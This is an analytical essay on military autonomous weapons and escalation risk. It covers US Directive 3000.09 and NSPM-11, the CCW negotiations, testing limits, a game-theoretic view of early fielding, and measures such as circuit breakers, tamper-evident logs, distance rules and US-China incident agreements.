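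The absence of crews may not explain this restraint, because the response to crewed aircraft was much the same. On 19 September three crewed Russian fighters flew into Estonian airspace for about 12 minutes. Allied jets intercepted them, Estonia asked for consultations, and nobody fired. NATO governments may have been determined to avoid a war with Russia, whatever crossed the border. No Russian crew died in any of these incidents, so we can't tell from them how much a death would have changed the response.

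### Why the lack of a known case proves little

There is no well-documented case in which an autonomous or networked system set off a wider clash that its owner's government had not chosen. But there have been few opportunities for this to happen, so the lack of cases is only weak evidence that the risk is low.

Most combat use of autonomous weapons has been between enemies already at war. A weapon that fires at the wrong moment in Zaporizhzhia adds one attack to thousands, while the same shot across a quiet border might start a war. Combat so far is therefore poor evidence of whether these weapons would make a crisis more likely to become a war. It would be good evidence of how often they hit the wrong target, but armies don't publish those figures.

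A flash war also needs automated forces on both sides, each permitted to respond to the other. But the drones near Bakhmut attacked soldiers and a truck, and those in Zaporizhzhia were aimed at fuel tanks. Even when an interceptor drone destroys an attack drone, the exchange normally ends there, because the target can't shoot back. Over Poland and Romania, pilots and commanders decided whether to fire. Both cases are consistent with the idea that people respond mildly to uncrewed intruders when they have time to think, but they don't show what would happen if software responded instead.

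Secrecy also hides part of the record. Small Wars Journal points out that a drone without a data link may leave no operator logs or video, which makes a violation harder to verify and easier to deny. Suppose three unintended clashes had occurred, each with an independent 30 per cent chance of becoming public by now. The chance that outsiders had heard of none would be 0.7³, or about 34 per cent.

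Delays in disclosure have a similar effect. The test near Bakhmut became public about two years later, and only because someone involved chose to talk about it. More of these weapons were in use by 2025 and 2026, but if that delay is typical, an incident from those years might not become public until 2027 or later.

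## Why does fielding move faster than testing and regulation?

Governments that wait for a well-documented accident before writing rules may wait years, as the long silence about the Bakhmut test suggests. Meanwhile, armed forces are adopting autonomous weapons on much shorter timetables.

| Step | Began | Due or completed | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Revision of Directive 3000.09 | 5 June 2026 | Due 3 September 2026 | 90 days |
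| Standard methods for testing military AI | 5 June 2026 | Due 3 October 2026 | 120 days |
| US Autonomous Warfare Command | 30 September 2026 | Due to start operating by 1 October 2027 | 1 year |
| CCW talks before members agreed to develop rules | 2013 | November 2026 | 13 years |
| CCW draft of those rules | November 2026 | Due in late 2028 | 2 years |

The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) oddly required the Pentagon to rewrite its directive on autonomous weapons a month before it had to submit standard ways of testing AI. As of early December 2026, three months after the directive's deadline, no revised version appears to be public, though the Pentagon may have finished one without releasing it. Until a new text appears, outsiders can't tell what has changed, and the 2023 version remains the best guide to American policy.

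Small Wars Journal's *Speed Over Caution* (2026) describes the memorandum as shifting priority from cautious governance to rapid adoption. This fits the memorandum's tone, but the memorandum also requires military AI to be reliable and controllable, meaning that people can monitor and correct it. It also calls for a national AI test range, subject to funding from Congress.

Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced the Autonomous Warfare Command in a speech on 30 September. He wants it to bring troops and entrepreneurs together in fast cycles of adaptation, and to move decisions and money closer to frontline units (Vincent, 2026, *U.S. creates new Autonomous Warfare Command*). A memo of 30 November sets dates for creating robotics careers, consulting Congress and nominating a commander, but none of the milestones Vincent lists concerns testing (Vincent, 2026, *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term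 deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*). The command needs new legislation. If Congress doesn't pass it, Hegseth "can delegate available authorities as necessary", according to the memo.

The United Nations has moved much more slowly. According to Just Security, CCW members took up the subject in 2013 and created a formal expert group in 2016, and a UN policy paper called in 2023 for a binding ban by 2026. On 21 November 2026, members agreed to start developing rules instead of adopting a ban, as The Science Diplomat reported in *U.N. advances autonomous weapons rules without committing to a treaty* (2026). They gave experts two years to write a text and left open whether it would be legally binding. By the time that text is due, the American command should have been operating for about a year.

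### Two reviews and a waiver

The American directive requires three senior officials to review and approve some autonomous weapons before formal development and again before fielding. The Pentagon's policy chief and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff take part in both reviews, joined by the head of research for the first and the head of acquisition for the second.

They check, among other things, that commanders can exercise appropriate judgement over the use of force, and that the weapon will stop or ask an operator if it can't finish its attack within the intended time and area. They also check the testing plans, the risks to anything other than the target, and the weapon's legality. Before the weapon is fielded, engineers must show that they can reprogram it quickly enough to correct unintended behaviour.

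No item on the Department of Defense's list covers how a rival's forces might react to the weapon. Testers must consider "possible adversary actions", but the directive mentions these mainly in relation to countermeasures and interference. A swarm could pass both reviews and still take part in the kind of runaway exchange that Altmann and Sauer describe.

The exemptions widen this gap. Supervised weapons that defend bases and crewed ships against sudden or massed attacks do not need senior review if they fire at equipment and not people. These weapons are among the fastest-reacting in service. The 2023 revision extended the exemption to networked defences located away from the base they protect. Breaking Defense inferred that such a weapon could still fire if the network failed and its distant supervisor could see nothing. That would be hard to reconcile with the directive's requirement that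 a supervisor be able to stop the attack.

The revision also exempted supervised weapons that defend uncrewed vehicles. Zachary Kallenborn, a policy researcher, told Breaking Defense that this exemption depended heavily on the word "defending". He gave the example of a supply-carrying robot dog with an automatic cannon for self-defence. If it wandered near enemy tanks, it could fight them without anyone having reviewed the weapon, even though tanks usually have people inside.

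In cases of "urgent military need", the deputy defense secretary can waive the senior review. The waiver does not cover the directive's separate section on testing, so a weapon that skips the review should still go through realistic tests. Since the 2026 defence act, the Pentagon has had to tell Congress about any waiver within 30 days of issuing it, including the reason and the expected duration (AGORA's *National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2026, Section 1061*). In an emergency, the weapon could therefore be in combat before Congress hears about the waiver.

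It is hard to say whether the reviews slow anything down. In 2019 a Pentagon spokesperson told Breaking Defense that no weapon had yet needed one. After the revision, officials stopped answering the question, according to DefenseScoop's *After 3000.09 update, DOD stays quiet on lethal autonomous weapon reviews* (2023). Nobody used the procedure in its first seven years, so it can't have delayed many weapons directly, though some developers may have avoided designs that would have required a review.

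Officials, too, sometimes describe the policy inaccurately. In June 2026, one told NOTUS that under the directive a human operator "has always been in the loop" when the military uses autonomous capabilities, but the directive's 2023 text does not require this.

### Software that changes after approval

A review covers the version of a weapon that officials examined. If engineers later change the software, the directive requires them to check that critical safety features still work. A new senior review is necessary only if the algorithms, missions, surroundings, targets or expected countermeasures "substantially differ" from those already approved.

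This is a sensible way to avoid a full review for every minor correction, but small changes can add up. If each of ten updates lets a drone attack 10 per cent more types of vehicle, its target list grows to about 2.6 times its original length, even though each update might look minor to the people who approve it.

The requirement for quick reprogramming lets engineers correct a dangerous fault within hours, but their changes can make old test results unreliable just as quickly. Under NSPM-11, companies must also not be able to materially modify military AI without the government's knowledge and approval. That should prevent some surprise updates, but a manufacturer that finds a serious fault may have to wait for permission to fix it.

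Policy has the same difficulty keeping up. The Pentagon revised the directive in 2023, more than ten years after the first version, and Michael Horowitz said then that a bureaucratic deadline had driven the timing. NSPM-11 now requires yearly reviews, but Senator Mike Rounds, a Republican, told NOTUS that a policy on this technology could be out of date within six months.

The Pentagon is trying to produce software faster. Harper (2026), in *Pentagon sets procedures for AI-assisted software development*, reports that new guidance on "Accelerated Mission Software" took effect in September. If AI lets programmers write updates faster, testers will also have to work faster or give each update less attention.

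### Counting the conditions

Testers can't try a weapon in every situation, because the conditions multiply. Suppose, as an invented example, that they want to test a drone in:

- 6 kinds of terrain
- 5 kinds of weather
- 4 levels of light
- 5 levels of jamming
- 8 types of target
- 6 kinds of decoy
- 10 enemy tactics

That makes 6 × 5 × 4 × 5 × 8 × 6 × 10 = 288,000 combinations. Ten trials of each would take 2.88 million flights, or about 79 years at 100 flights a day. Even then, ten trials without an error for any one combination would be statistically compatible with an error rate as high as 26 per cent.

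A well-known engineering shortcut is to test every pair of conditions instead of every full combination. One flight tests many pairs at once, such as fog with heavy jamming and fog with a decoy tank. Covering all the pairs here takes at least 80 flights, because each of the 10 tactics must be paired with each of the 8 types of target. At the same rate, 80 flights would take less than a day. Covering every set of three conditions takes at least 480 flights.

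Testing pairs of conditions works well if most faults need only one or two conditions to appear. But the F/A-18 shootdown of 2003 required three conditions at once, and a test of pairs could easily have missed it. Simulation helps because a computer can run millions of virtual missions, but only in conditions that somebody thought to include. The enemy is also trying to find tactics that the tests don't cover.

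The directive accounts for some of this by requiring testers to look for "unanticipated emergent behavior" and to keep monitoring weapons in service for changes that call for more tests. This work needs skilled people, but in May 2025 Hegseth ordered the Pentagon's central testing office to cut its staff to 46, about half the previous number. The Pentagon's latest budget request would also cut the office's funding by two-thirds, according to *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (Liang, 2026).

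By contrast, spending on the weapons themselves is rising. CSIS reports that the Pentagon set up the Defense Autonomous Warfare Group in late 2025 with $225 million, and that the 2027 request for the group is roughly $54 billion. This comparison exaggerates the imbalance somewhat, because the services run many of their own tests and some of the $54 billion could pay for testing. But the central testing office matters because it can judge a weapon without having a stake in buying it.

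### The fear of falling behind

Two governments could both want thorough testing and still skip it. In the table below, each can wait until its tests are complete or field its weapons early. The numbers are invented, and the first number in each pair is the value to government A.

| | B waits | B fields early |
|---|---|---|
| **A waits** | 4, 4 | 0, 3 |
| **A fields early** | 3, 0 | 2, 2 |

Both sides do best if they both wait, because they end up with reliable weapons and neither falls behind. The worst result for either side is to wait while the other fields its weapons early.

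If A thinks B will wait with probability *q*, waiting is worth 4*q* to A and fielding early is worth 3*q* + 2(1 − *q*), or 2 + *q*. Waiting is better only if *q* is above two-thirds. A government that thinks its rival is 60 per cent likely to wait can expect 2.4 from waiting and 2.6 from fielding early, so it fields early. If B reasons the same way, both field early and get 2, although both would have preferred to wait and get 4.

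B may also field early because it expects A to doubt that B will wait. For both to hold off, each government must therefore be willing to wait, believe that the other is willing, and believe that the other trusts it to wait.

A government that can catch up quickly loses less by waiting while its rival fields. If waiting alone is worth 1 instead of 0, the threshold falls from two-thirds to a half, and the government in the example now waits. But if being the only side with the new weapons is worth 5, perhaps because the weapons would win a war outright, fielding early is better whatever the rival does, and reassurance alone would not change the government's decision. The case for restraint is much stronger if early fielding brings only a brief advantage, as most of the history of military technology suggests.

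Officials often talk like players in this game. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* notes that some American defence leaders think the United States may have to develop lethal autonomous weapons if its competitors do. NSPM-11 likewise says that competitors use military AI "with little regard for appropriate human oversight".

It is less clear how far ahead those competitors are. In February 2025 Russia deployed the V2U, a drone that Ukrainian intelligence described as autonomous and that can reportedly find and attack targets without an operator. CSIS says in one place that no one has fielded a fully autonomous drone, though Russia has come closest, and in another that Russia is already fielding fully autonomous systems. The difference matters for American policy because only the second statement suggests that the United States is behind. Russia also worries about falling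 behind, and CSIS reports that it is hurrying to build an equivalent of Ukraine's Delta software.

Drone attacks add more immediate pressure. When Hegseth issued a directive in October to speed up defences against drones, a spokesperson for the counter-drone task force said it would not accept "a slow-moving bureaucracy when faced with a fast-moving threat" (Vincent, 2026, *Hegseth issues new directive to hasten U.S. military’s counter-drone pursuits*). In November, Hegseth had to issue a corrected copy of recent guidance on shortening approvals for counter-drone weapons (Vincent, 2026, *Hegseth issues ‘corrected copy’ of recently unveiled counter-drone guidance*).

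### Objections in Congress

In his June letter to Hegseth, Senator Gallego (2026) worried that autonomous weapons could harm American alliances as well as American troops. He argued that if one killed allied soldiers or civilians in a country that hosts American forces, the host might close its bases or airspace to the United States. An adversary who expected this could try to cause such an accident by manipulating a weapon that the Pentagon had fielded too quickly.

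This resembles the earlier example in which a third government used decoys to set two rivals against each other, but the aim here is to break up an alliance. Gallego offered no evidence that anyone was planning this, but he asked whether the Pentagon had assessed the possibility. He also asked whether allies knew when autonomous weapons were on their territory or passing through it. That seems a modest request, and an ally that learns of a weapon only after an accident will probably react more harshly. He wanted answers by 26 June, and about a week after sending the letter he told NOTUS he had heard nothing.

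Two other Democratic senators, Coons and Reed (2026), proposed the *Responsible Artificial Intelligence Defense Act of 2026*, which would put the review process into law and stop a defense secretary from removing it with a new directive. Under the bill, official policy would be to "maximize uses of autonomy" as far as practicable, while requiring rigorous human oversight and forbidding AI to decide on a nuclear launch.

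The bill would change the current process in several ways:

| | Directive 3000.09 (2023) | Coons-Reed bill |
|---|---|---|
| What officials review | Autonomous weapons outside the exemptions | Those weapons and other military AI |
| When the reviews start | Before formal development | Before prototyping or formal development |
| Who approves fielding | Three senior officials | The head of research, after consulting the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs |
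| How long approval lasts | Until the weapon changes substantially | Three years |

Including other military AI would add decision-support software such as Maven, which the directive's reviews don't cover. An expiry date is also a good idea, because it forces a new review of a weapon that has changed gradually. But a drone updated monthly would go through 36 versions in the three years between reviews, and the bill treats substantially similar variants as already approved.

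Putting the head of research, Emil Michael, in charge may weaken the review, because he would be judging weapons whose development is part of his job. He is also the Pentagon's chief technology officer and leads a project on the technologies the military should master next.

The bill's exemptions pose a greater risk of escalation than the directive's. The bill excludes supervised weapons that intercept sudden or massed attacks, whether or not they protect people. Its testing duties have the same scope, so they would seem not to cover these weapons either, whereas the directive exempts such weapons only from senior review. Testing of the fastest defences would then depend on the revised directive.

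On 10 June the Senate Armed Services Committee included most of the proposal in its draft of the annual defence bill, with support from the Republican majority. Liang reports that the committee's text also calls for ways to stop an attack, records of how a weapon chose its targets, and data collection on failures and near misses. Data on near misses would be especially useful, because most of them are missing from the public record. The House version gives the Pentagon much more freedom, and Liang thought it uncertain whether the Senate's rules would pass Congress.

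### What the Geneva talks leave out

The CCW talks deal mainly with humanitarian law, which protects civilians and limits suffering in war. The expert group's 2025 working draft would require human judgement and control suited to the circumstances, and limits on a weapon's targets, area, operating time and scale. That September, 42 states told the group in a joint statement that they were ready to negotiate on the basis of the draft, according to The Cove, an Australian Army website.

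Such limits would also make escalation less likely, but a weapon could obey humanitarian law and still start a war. Suppose that during a crisis a drone correctly identifies a rival's warship, with no civilians nearby, and sinks it. The strike achieves what rules on distinguishing military targets from civilians are meant to achieve, but the rival may still respond with its full military force.

The gap is partly due to how the law is designed. Humanitarian law governs how sides fight, while the UN Charter governs whether a state may use force. The CCW applies to armed conflicts and occupations, so it has little bearing on patrols in the tense weeks before a war. In a 2023 resolution, the General Assembly listed an arms race and a lower threshold for conflict among the concerns about autonomous weapons, but listing these concerns doesn't oblige anyone to program a swarm differently.

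China's position shows how a ban could sound strict but cover very little. In a 2022 working paper for the CCW, China described unacceptable weapons as lethal, free of human control throughout their task, impossible to stop, indiscriminate, and able to learn in ways that exceed human expectations. If a weapon must have all five features to count as unacceptable, a working off switch would exempt it. The Harpy would probably also be exempt, since it attacks only radars. Still, China treats the inability to stop a weapon as a danger in itself, which is closer to concerns about escalation than most of the humanitarian debate is.

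Russia has long argued that existing law is enough and has resisted binding rules. The Science Diplomat reports that the United States proposed a five-year path to a nonbinding agreement. The CCW works by consensus, so any member government can block a text. If ten sceptical governments each had an independent 90 per cent chance of accepting a draft, all ten would accept it about 35 per cent of the time. Negotiators therefore have a reason to keep the wording vague. The American, British and NATO standards for human control already use different phrases that no one has defined precisely.

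### The case for speed

Delay also carries risks. CSIS points out that when Iran shot down an American F-15E in April 2026, the operation to rescue its two crew members involved 155 aircraft and hundreds of people. An uncrewed aircraft would have needed no rescue. Armies losing soldiers every day have good reason to use an imperfect weapon now rather than wait until next year for a better one.

Whether fielding a system early saves lives depends on the situation. In an invented example, a new drone defence would save five soldiers a month in a war, and six more months of testing would remove a flaw that has a 10 per cent chance of killing 40 friendly troops. Waiting would lead to 30 deaths, while the flaw would kill four troops on average, so the army should field the defence at once. But in a tense peace, the defence saves nobody during those six months unless an attack comes. If the same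 flaw has a 1 per cent chance of starting a war that kills 10,000 people, it would kill 100 people on average, and testing first is clearly better.

Supporters of speed would reply that this leaves out deterrence. If the missing defence made an enemy 1 percentage point more likely to start that war, waiting would also lead to 100 deaths on average, making the two choices equal. Nobody can estimate either percentage with much confidence, but the calculation shows why evidence from Ukraine, where the war has already started, is a poor guide to how quickly a country at peace should field the same weapons.

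Some also point out that existing law already applies to these weapons, and the directive requires lawyers to review every autonomous and semi-autonomous weapon that the Pentagon acquires or modifies. This is a good answer to people who say the weapons operate in a legal vacuum, but a weaker one to worries about escalation, because a legal review would not normally predict how a rival's software will respond.

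Early rules may also fit the technology badly, as the 2017 British definition and definitions built around single drones suggest. Horowitz told NOTUS that he helped draft the current directive so that it could adapt to new technology. He is not very worried about the revision because he trusts the military to want reliable weapons, though he would like Congress to pass a law protecting human decisions about force. Rules about what people must be able to do, such as stop an attack or confine it to an area, will probably stay useful longer than rules that depend on how a weapon works.

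CSIS argues that "indefinite caution is not a neutral posture", because Russia learns from each use of its drones while the United States deliberates. It recommends that American forces start experimenting now in their own exercises, where they control the conditions, and systematically study how the systems behave and fail before giving them more autonomy. That would be a good way to move quickly without learning every lesson in combat, but it would require more testers, and the Pentagon has been cutting their number.

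## What could keep a machine error from becoming a war?

More testing would catch some errors before a weapon reaches a contested border, but not all of them, so governments also need ways to limit the consequences of the rest. Several measures could stop a false signal from leading to a wider war. Some would work only after the shooting ends, when leaders are deciding how to interpret it.

| Measure | What it interrupts | Main military cost |
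|---|---|---|
| Limits on area, duration and target type | Encounters that could produce a false sign | The weapon misses targets outside its limits |
| Holding fire when links fail | Attacks that the owner can no longer call off | An enemy can stop an attack by jamming |
| Automatic pauses | The exchange of replies | An enemy may keep shooting during the pause |
| Human approval | The first shot, or a step to heavier attacks | Delay |
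| Secure logs | Retaliation for an error that looks deliberate | Rivals learn how the weapon works |
| Distance rules | The closeness that forces fast reactions | Less surveillance of the rival |
| Hotlines and advance notice | Misreading of the other side's acts | Rivals learn about plans and movements |

No one is known to have tried these measures with two opposing autonomous forces in a real crisis. The evidence for them comes from older weapons, stock markets, experiments and agreements between crewed forces.

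### Limits that a rival can see

Suppose a drone is allowed to search 10,000 square kilometres for eight hours, and 40 foreign vessels are in that area at any time. That is 320 vessel-hours in which it could mistake one of them for an attacker. If its owner cuts the area to 500 square kilometres and the time to one hour, the area would contain about two vessels, and the total would fall to about two vessel-hours.

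A rival can see some of a weapon's physical limits, but not the limits written in its software. A drone that flies at 100 km/h on a 20-minute battery can travel only about 33 kilometres, whatever its code permits. The rival could work this out from a captured drone, so a small battery is more convincing than a promise to limit range. It also restricts the owner more, because the owner can't extend the drone's range when a war starts.

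Limits on what autonomous weapons may attack could keep a conventional clash away from nuclear forces. Altmann and Sauer consider an agreement that would forbid autonomous attacks on nuclear weapons. This would be fairly easy for silos, since both sides know where they are and could exclude their coordinates. Mobile launchers would be harder, because the software would have to recognise them and their owner is unlikely to supply the images needed. A radar that serves both conventional and nuclear forces is harder still, because an agreement to spare it would also protect an ordinary military target.

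The evidence for tight limits is mostly indirect. Patriot batteries made deadly mistakes in 2003, but they could hit only what flew within their range, and each mistake destroyed one aircraft.

### When the link fails

One remedy for stop orders that never arrive is to make permission to attack expire unless operators renew it. If permission lasts ten minutes from the last contact, an unwanted attack can continue for at most ten minutes after the link fails, and a five-minute burst of jamming does not interrupt the mission. But an enemy who jams for an hour prevents 50 minutes of attacks. A government could use short permissions on peacetime patrols and much longer ones in a war.

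A rival could jam a drone to check whether it holds fire by default when it loses its signal. But the test would itself be provocative, and its result would be valid only until the next software update. Armies at war have so far had good reason to choose the opposite default. Ukraine's Security Service says that some of the Spiderweb drones that lost their signal continued towards their targets. Holding fire therefore seems a more realistic rule for patrols before a war than for weapons used during one.

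### Circuit breakers without an exchange

The Center for Ethics and the Rule of Law proposes a military version of the circuit breakers that stop trading when prices move too fast. The New York Stock Exchange introduced a market-wide halt after the crash of 1987. After the crash of 2010 exposed the limits of that halt, markets added halts for individual stocks.

Battlefield software would calculate an "escalation metric" from measures such as the number of combatants, the spread of fighting to new fronts and the variety of weapons in use. If the metric passed a set level, autonomous weapons and decision-support systems on all sides would pause or scale back their attacks. Surveillance would continue so that commanders could see what was happening. A treaty would require every party to install the mechanism.

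In the earlier toy model, where each reply was 10 per cent stronger than the act before it, the two swarms fired about 180 shots in the first minute. If both paused once their combined total passed 20 shots, they would stop after 22 seconds, having fired about 21. The exchange would still cause a diplomatic row, but possibly only over lost drones.

No authority can halt two armies as a stock exchange halts its traders. But if two swarms are firing at each other purely by accident, a circuit breaker that pauses one of them could end the fighting without a treaty, because the other would soon have nothing left to respond to.

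The breaker may work poorly if one side is attacking on purpose. The center accepts that an aggressor might reach its objectives without triggering it. An aggressor could also trigger it deliberately by firing 100 missiles at once, then benefit from the pause that follows. The center suggests letting defenders respond proportionally, but after a false alarm both sides would believe they were defending themselves. If each matched the other's last attack exactly, the exchange would continue at the same level.

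Decentralised forces would also struggle to measure escalation. Suppose jamming splits a swarm into five groups, and each group detects only four of the first 20 shots. No group has reached the threshold, although the swarm as a whole has.

Rivals would also struggle to verify a circuit breaker, because an inspector who tested it would learn how much violence it tolerates. The evidence that such pauses work comes from financial markets, where a minute's delay can lose money but does not put ships at risk. The center wants the Pentagon's AI office to test the idea in simulations, which would be a cheap way to find out whether the metric can distinguish a skirmish from an invasion.

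### What a person can check in ten seconds

Human approval is most useful for a few important decisions. A navy might let its defences shoot down incoming missiles automatically, but require an officer's approval to fire first, attack a crewed vessel or strike across a border. Automatic interception would give the officer time to think about those decisions.

Human approval helps only if the person can learn something the machine has not already taken into account. The times in this table are rough guesses, but they show how quickly a deadline can leave no time for the useful checks.

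| Time to decide | What the person can do |
|---|---|
| 10 seconds | Read the software's classification and glance at its evidence |
| 1 minute | Check an identification signal or one other sensor |
| 10 minutes | Call another unit and compare original sensor readings |
| Several hours | Ask the other government and examine its answer |

An officer with ten seconds to decide sees little except the software's conclusion. If a glint has fooled the sensor, the screen shows a missile, and the officer has no reason to doubt it. Refusing also feels dangerous, because a mistake could kill the officer's own crew within a minute, rather than the strangers who would die from a wrong approval. The center warns that such deadlines could reduce human judgement to "a procedural step". It also thinks that without a way to make all sides stop, requiring a person's approval may only delay escalation and might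 make it worse.

Quick human checks have some value, since the West Point cadets rejected most of an AI's false identifications, though they were not under fire. Petrov's alarm is a better model for a crisis, because he could consult a second kind of sensor.

A rival can't verify that a person approves each attack. Altmann and Sauer note that a remotely controlled drone and an autonomous one may look identical, because autonomy could be "little more than a checkbox" on a screen.

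### Proving that an attack was a mistake

Because weapons are so difficult to inspect beforehand, Altmann and Sauer propose checking afterwards. Each weapon would carry a "glass box" that securely records the sensor and control data passing between the weapon and its human operators. If another state suspected an illegal autonomous attack, the owner would have to give the encrypted records to an international monitoring organisation.

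The records were designed to check compliance with a treaty on human control, but they could also help a government show that an attack was an error, which Horowitz describes as difficult when software is involved. They would interrupt escalation late, after people may have died but before leaders have decided to retaliate.

The recorder would need protection against later editing. One common method gives every record a digital fingerprint, a short code that changes if anyone alters the data. Each fingerprint also depends on the one before it:

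fingerprint *n* = *H*(record *n*, fingerprint *n* − 1)

Here *H* is a published mathematical function that anyone can compute but nobody can practically reverse. If the owner regularly deposits the latest fingerprint with a neutral body, it can't rewrite an earlier record without invalidating every later fingerprint. Altmann and Sauer suggest blockchain, which uses a similar chain, as one possible way to make the records resistant to manipulation.

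An unaltered record can still be misleading. A government planning a deniable attack could stage the malfunction in advance, so that the recorder logs what looks like a real fault, or give the order by telephone, so that it never appears in the log. Suppose that a genuine fault yields a convincing log 90 per cent of the time and a faked fault does so 10 per cent of the time. A victim who initially thought a fault and an attack equally likely would put the chance of an attack at only 10 per cent after seeing such a log. The victim in the earlier example, who was 96 per cent sure of intent after three incidents, would still put it at a little under three-quarters.

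Logs would also have practical problems. A drone that explodes on its target may destroy its recorder, and one that flies in radio silence can't send the data home first. Investigators also need time, as the delayed findings on the British Tornado showed.

Releasing the records would reveal what the owner's sensors can see and what makes its weapons fire, which would help an enemy with decoys. Giving them to a neutral body instead of the victim would reduce that risk. A standing duty to release the records would also be much better than a voluntary offer, because a government that could choose would release only those that cleared it.

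### What two navies agreed in 1972

Measures between states depend less on inspecting software. Horowitz, in *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability*, recommends confidence-building measures, such as notification and shared rules of behaviour, which make states less likely to misread each other. These measures are usually less formal than arms-control treaties and rely on rivals' shared interest in avoiding an unwanted war.

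His model is the Incidents at Sea Agreement, which the United States and the Soviet Union signed in May 1972 after years of collisions and near-collisions between their warships. Its main terms were practical:

- Ships had to stay well clear of one another, and those watching the other side's ships had to keep far enough away to avoid a collision.
- Crews could not simulate attacks by aiming guns, missile launchers or torpedo tubes at passing ships, or shine searchlights at their bridges.
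- Ships had to use agreed signals to announce their manoeuvres.
- Each side had to give notice, normally three to five days ahead, of actions that could endanger ships or aircraft.
- The navies exchanged information about incidents through their attachés and met every year to review how the agreement was working.

The agreement did not limit the number or type of ships, so neither navy had to give up much. Each could also check most of the rules by sight, since a captain can see a gun turning towards his ship. The agreement relied more on professional sailors on both sides wanting to avoid a fatal collision than on trust between their governments.

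Horowitz judges that the 1972 Incidents at Sea Agreement between the United States and the Soviet Union reduced the risk of accidental conflict, "albeit mildly". American officials reported fewer serious incidents afterwards, but relations between the two countries were also improving in the early 1970s, so the agreement's own effect is hard to isolate. It could not stop deliberate confrontation. In February 1988, Soviet ships intentionally bumped two American warships in the Black Sea in a dispute over the right to sail there. Both navies nevertheless kept the agreement.

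### An agreement for ships without captains

Horowitz proposes a similar arrangement, an Autonomous Incidents Agreement, under which governments would share information about the autonomous systems they deploy and notify one another in ways that could stop an accident from escalating. He thinks it could build on existing talks between the United States and China about safety at sea. The agreement would counter misreadings of an accident rather than prevent the accident itself, and he expects it to work best in peacetime.

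Some terms of the 1972 Incidents at Sea Agreement would carry over easily to uncrewed boats, which can keep their distance and give notice of an exercise as well as crewed ones can, but the other terms depended on having people aboard.

A captain who aims a gun at a passing ship makes a visible threat, but a drone may give no outward sign that its software has selected a target. If the drone attacks by crashing into its target, every close approach looks like a threat. A drone may also be unable to interpret a flag signal or radio call, so the two sides would need signals that software could read, which hackers or third parties could imitate. A warship's nationality is usually visible, while a small drone might belong to either navy, a proxy or a smuggler.

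Autonomy also changes how a military takes responsibility for reckless behaviour. After a complaint, an admiral could reprimand a reckless captain, and other captains would hear about it. With drones, an engineer can correct the fault across the whole fleet overnight, which is an advantage over human crews, but the other side can't easily tell whether anyone has made the correction.

Horowitz recognises that outsiders can't observe how autonomous a system is, so some uncertainty would remain even if everyone kept to the agreement. Disclosure is also difficult, because if the United States explained how it prevents a certain failure, China could use the advice to make its own weapons more reliable and therefore more effective. He thinks the easiest measures to agree on might resemble permissive action links, which prevent unauthorised use of a nuclear weapon, because these locks improve safety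 without improving the weapon's performance. The equivalent for AI is still unclear.

A distance rule seems the most promising term to start with, because a rival can verify it by radar without knowing the software. It also removes the closeness that the flash-war argument assumes. The right distance depends on the weapon's speed. At 25 kilometres, a drone flying at 150 km/h takes ten minutes to arrive, which leaves time for a phone call. A missile travelling a kilometre a second takes 25 seconds, so a rule written for drones would do little about missiles.

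Altmann and Sauer consider a strong form of this idea, in which the leading powers would limit or rule out encounters between autonomous swarms. They think this would address escalation, but that no government with such weapons would accept losing military capability. Their view may be too pessimistic for milder versions. Navies already keep some distance for safety, and a government can give up 25 kilometres of open sea more easily than a weapon. In disputed waters, though, both sides would ask who has to move back, and accepting the rule might look like giving up a claim.

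Hotlines help later, once leaders need to know what happened. They cost almost nothing, but they work only if the other side answers. After American fighters shot down a Chinese balloon in February 2023, China's defence minister declined a call from his American counterpart. Even when a call goes through, a denial may not be convincing, as the 1983 alarm suggested, because a dishonest government could make the same denial. The caller would be much more convincing if his government also did something a dishonest one would avoid, such as withdrawing the rest of the swarm or handing over its logs. Advance notice of an exercise is useful for the same reason, because a rival can check whether the forces behave as announced.

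### What governments have agreed

Diplomacy has produced several statements about military AI, but they differ a good deal in form.

| Date | Step | Form | Content |
|---|---|---|---|
| February 2023 | Political Declaration on military AI | Written and not legally binding | Shared norms for responsible use |
| November 2024 | Biden and Xi on nuclear weapons | Announcement after a leaders' meeting | Humans should control the use of nuclear weapons |
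| September 2026 | US-China AI dialogue and incident channel | Written announcements by both governments | Regular talks and a way to communicate about incidents |
| November 2026 | Trump and Xi in Shenzhen | An American official's spoken account | Humans should be involved in military decisions that use AI |

The United States launched the Political Declaration, and sixty countries have endorsed it, according to Horowitz. Among other things, it calls on them to be able to detect unintended consequences and to disengage or deactivate systems that misbehave. Those abilities could help keep an error from escalating, but the declaration has no inspections, and China and Russia did not join at its launch. The endorsements suggest that many governments share the concern, but they are weaker evidence that any government has changed a weapon.

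The 2024 statement covers a narrower but more dangerous decision. Like the British and French pledges of 2022, it has no means of verification. Horowitz expects governments that doubt their second-strike capability to be the least willing to sign a firmer version, so the states most tempted to automate may not join.

The September 2026 commitments followed Xi's state visit to Washington. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both governments' texts, which are almost identical except that the White House calls AI "super intelligence". The two governments set up a dialogue on AI's risks and benefits, with the next exchange due in November, and agreed to establish a channel for AI incidents. The published sentences don't define an incident or specify who would answer, so it is unclear whether the channel would cover a drone that fires by mistake or only, say, a civilian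 AI system that escapes control.

In a more clearly military promise on the same Chinese list, the two armed forces agreed to conclude a memorandum on crisis communication and prevention "as soon as possible" (Xinhua, *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings*, 2026). Their working group on the subject met in Washington on 2 and 3 November (Global Times, *Chinese and US defense establishments maintain coordination on dialogues at different levels*, 2026). In mid-November, the memorandum was still under negotiation. Церковный (2026), in *США и Китай готовят меморандум для предотвращения военных инцидентов*, relays a South China Morning Post report that disagreements inside the American administration were slowing the talks.

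The two militaries also have rules of behaviour for encounters at sea and in the air, which are close to a modern version of the 1972 agreement. They reviewed how these rules had worked over the year at a meeting in Shanghai that ended on 20 November, as Global Times' *China, US hold military maritime safety talks in Shanghai* (2026) reports. This forum would be a natural place to discuss uncrewed vehicles, because the officers who attend already deal with close encounters.

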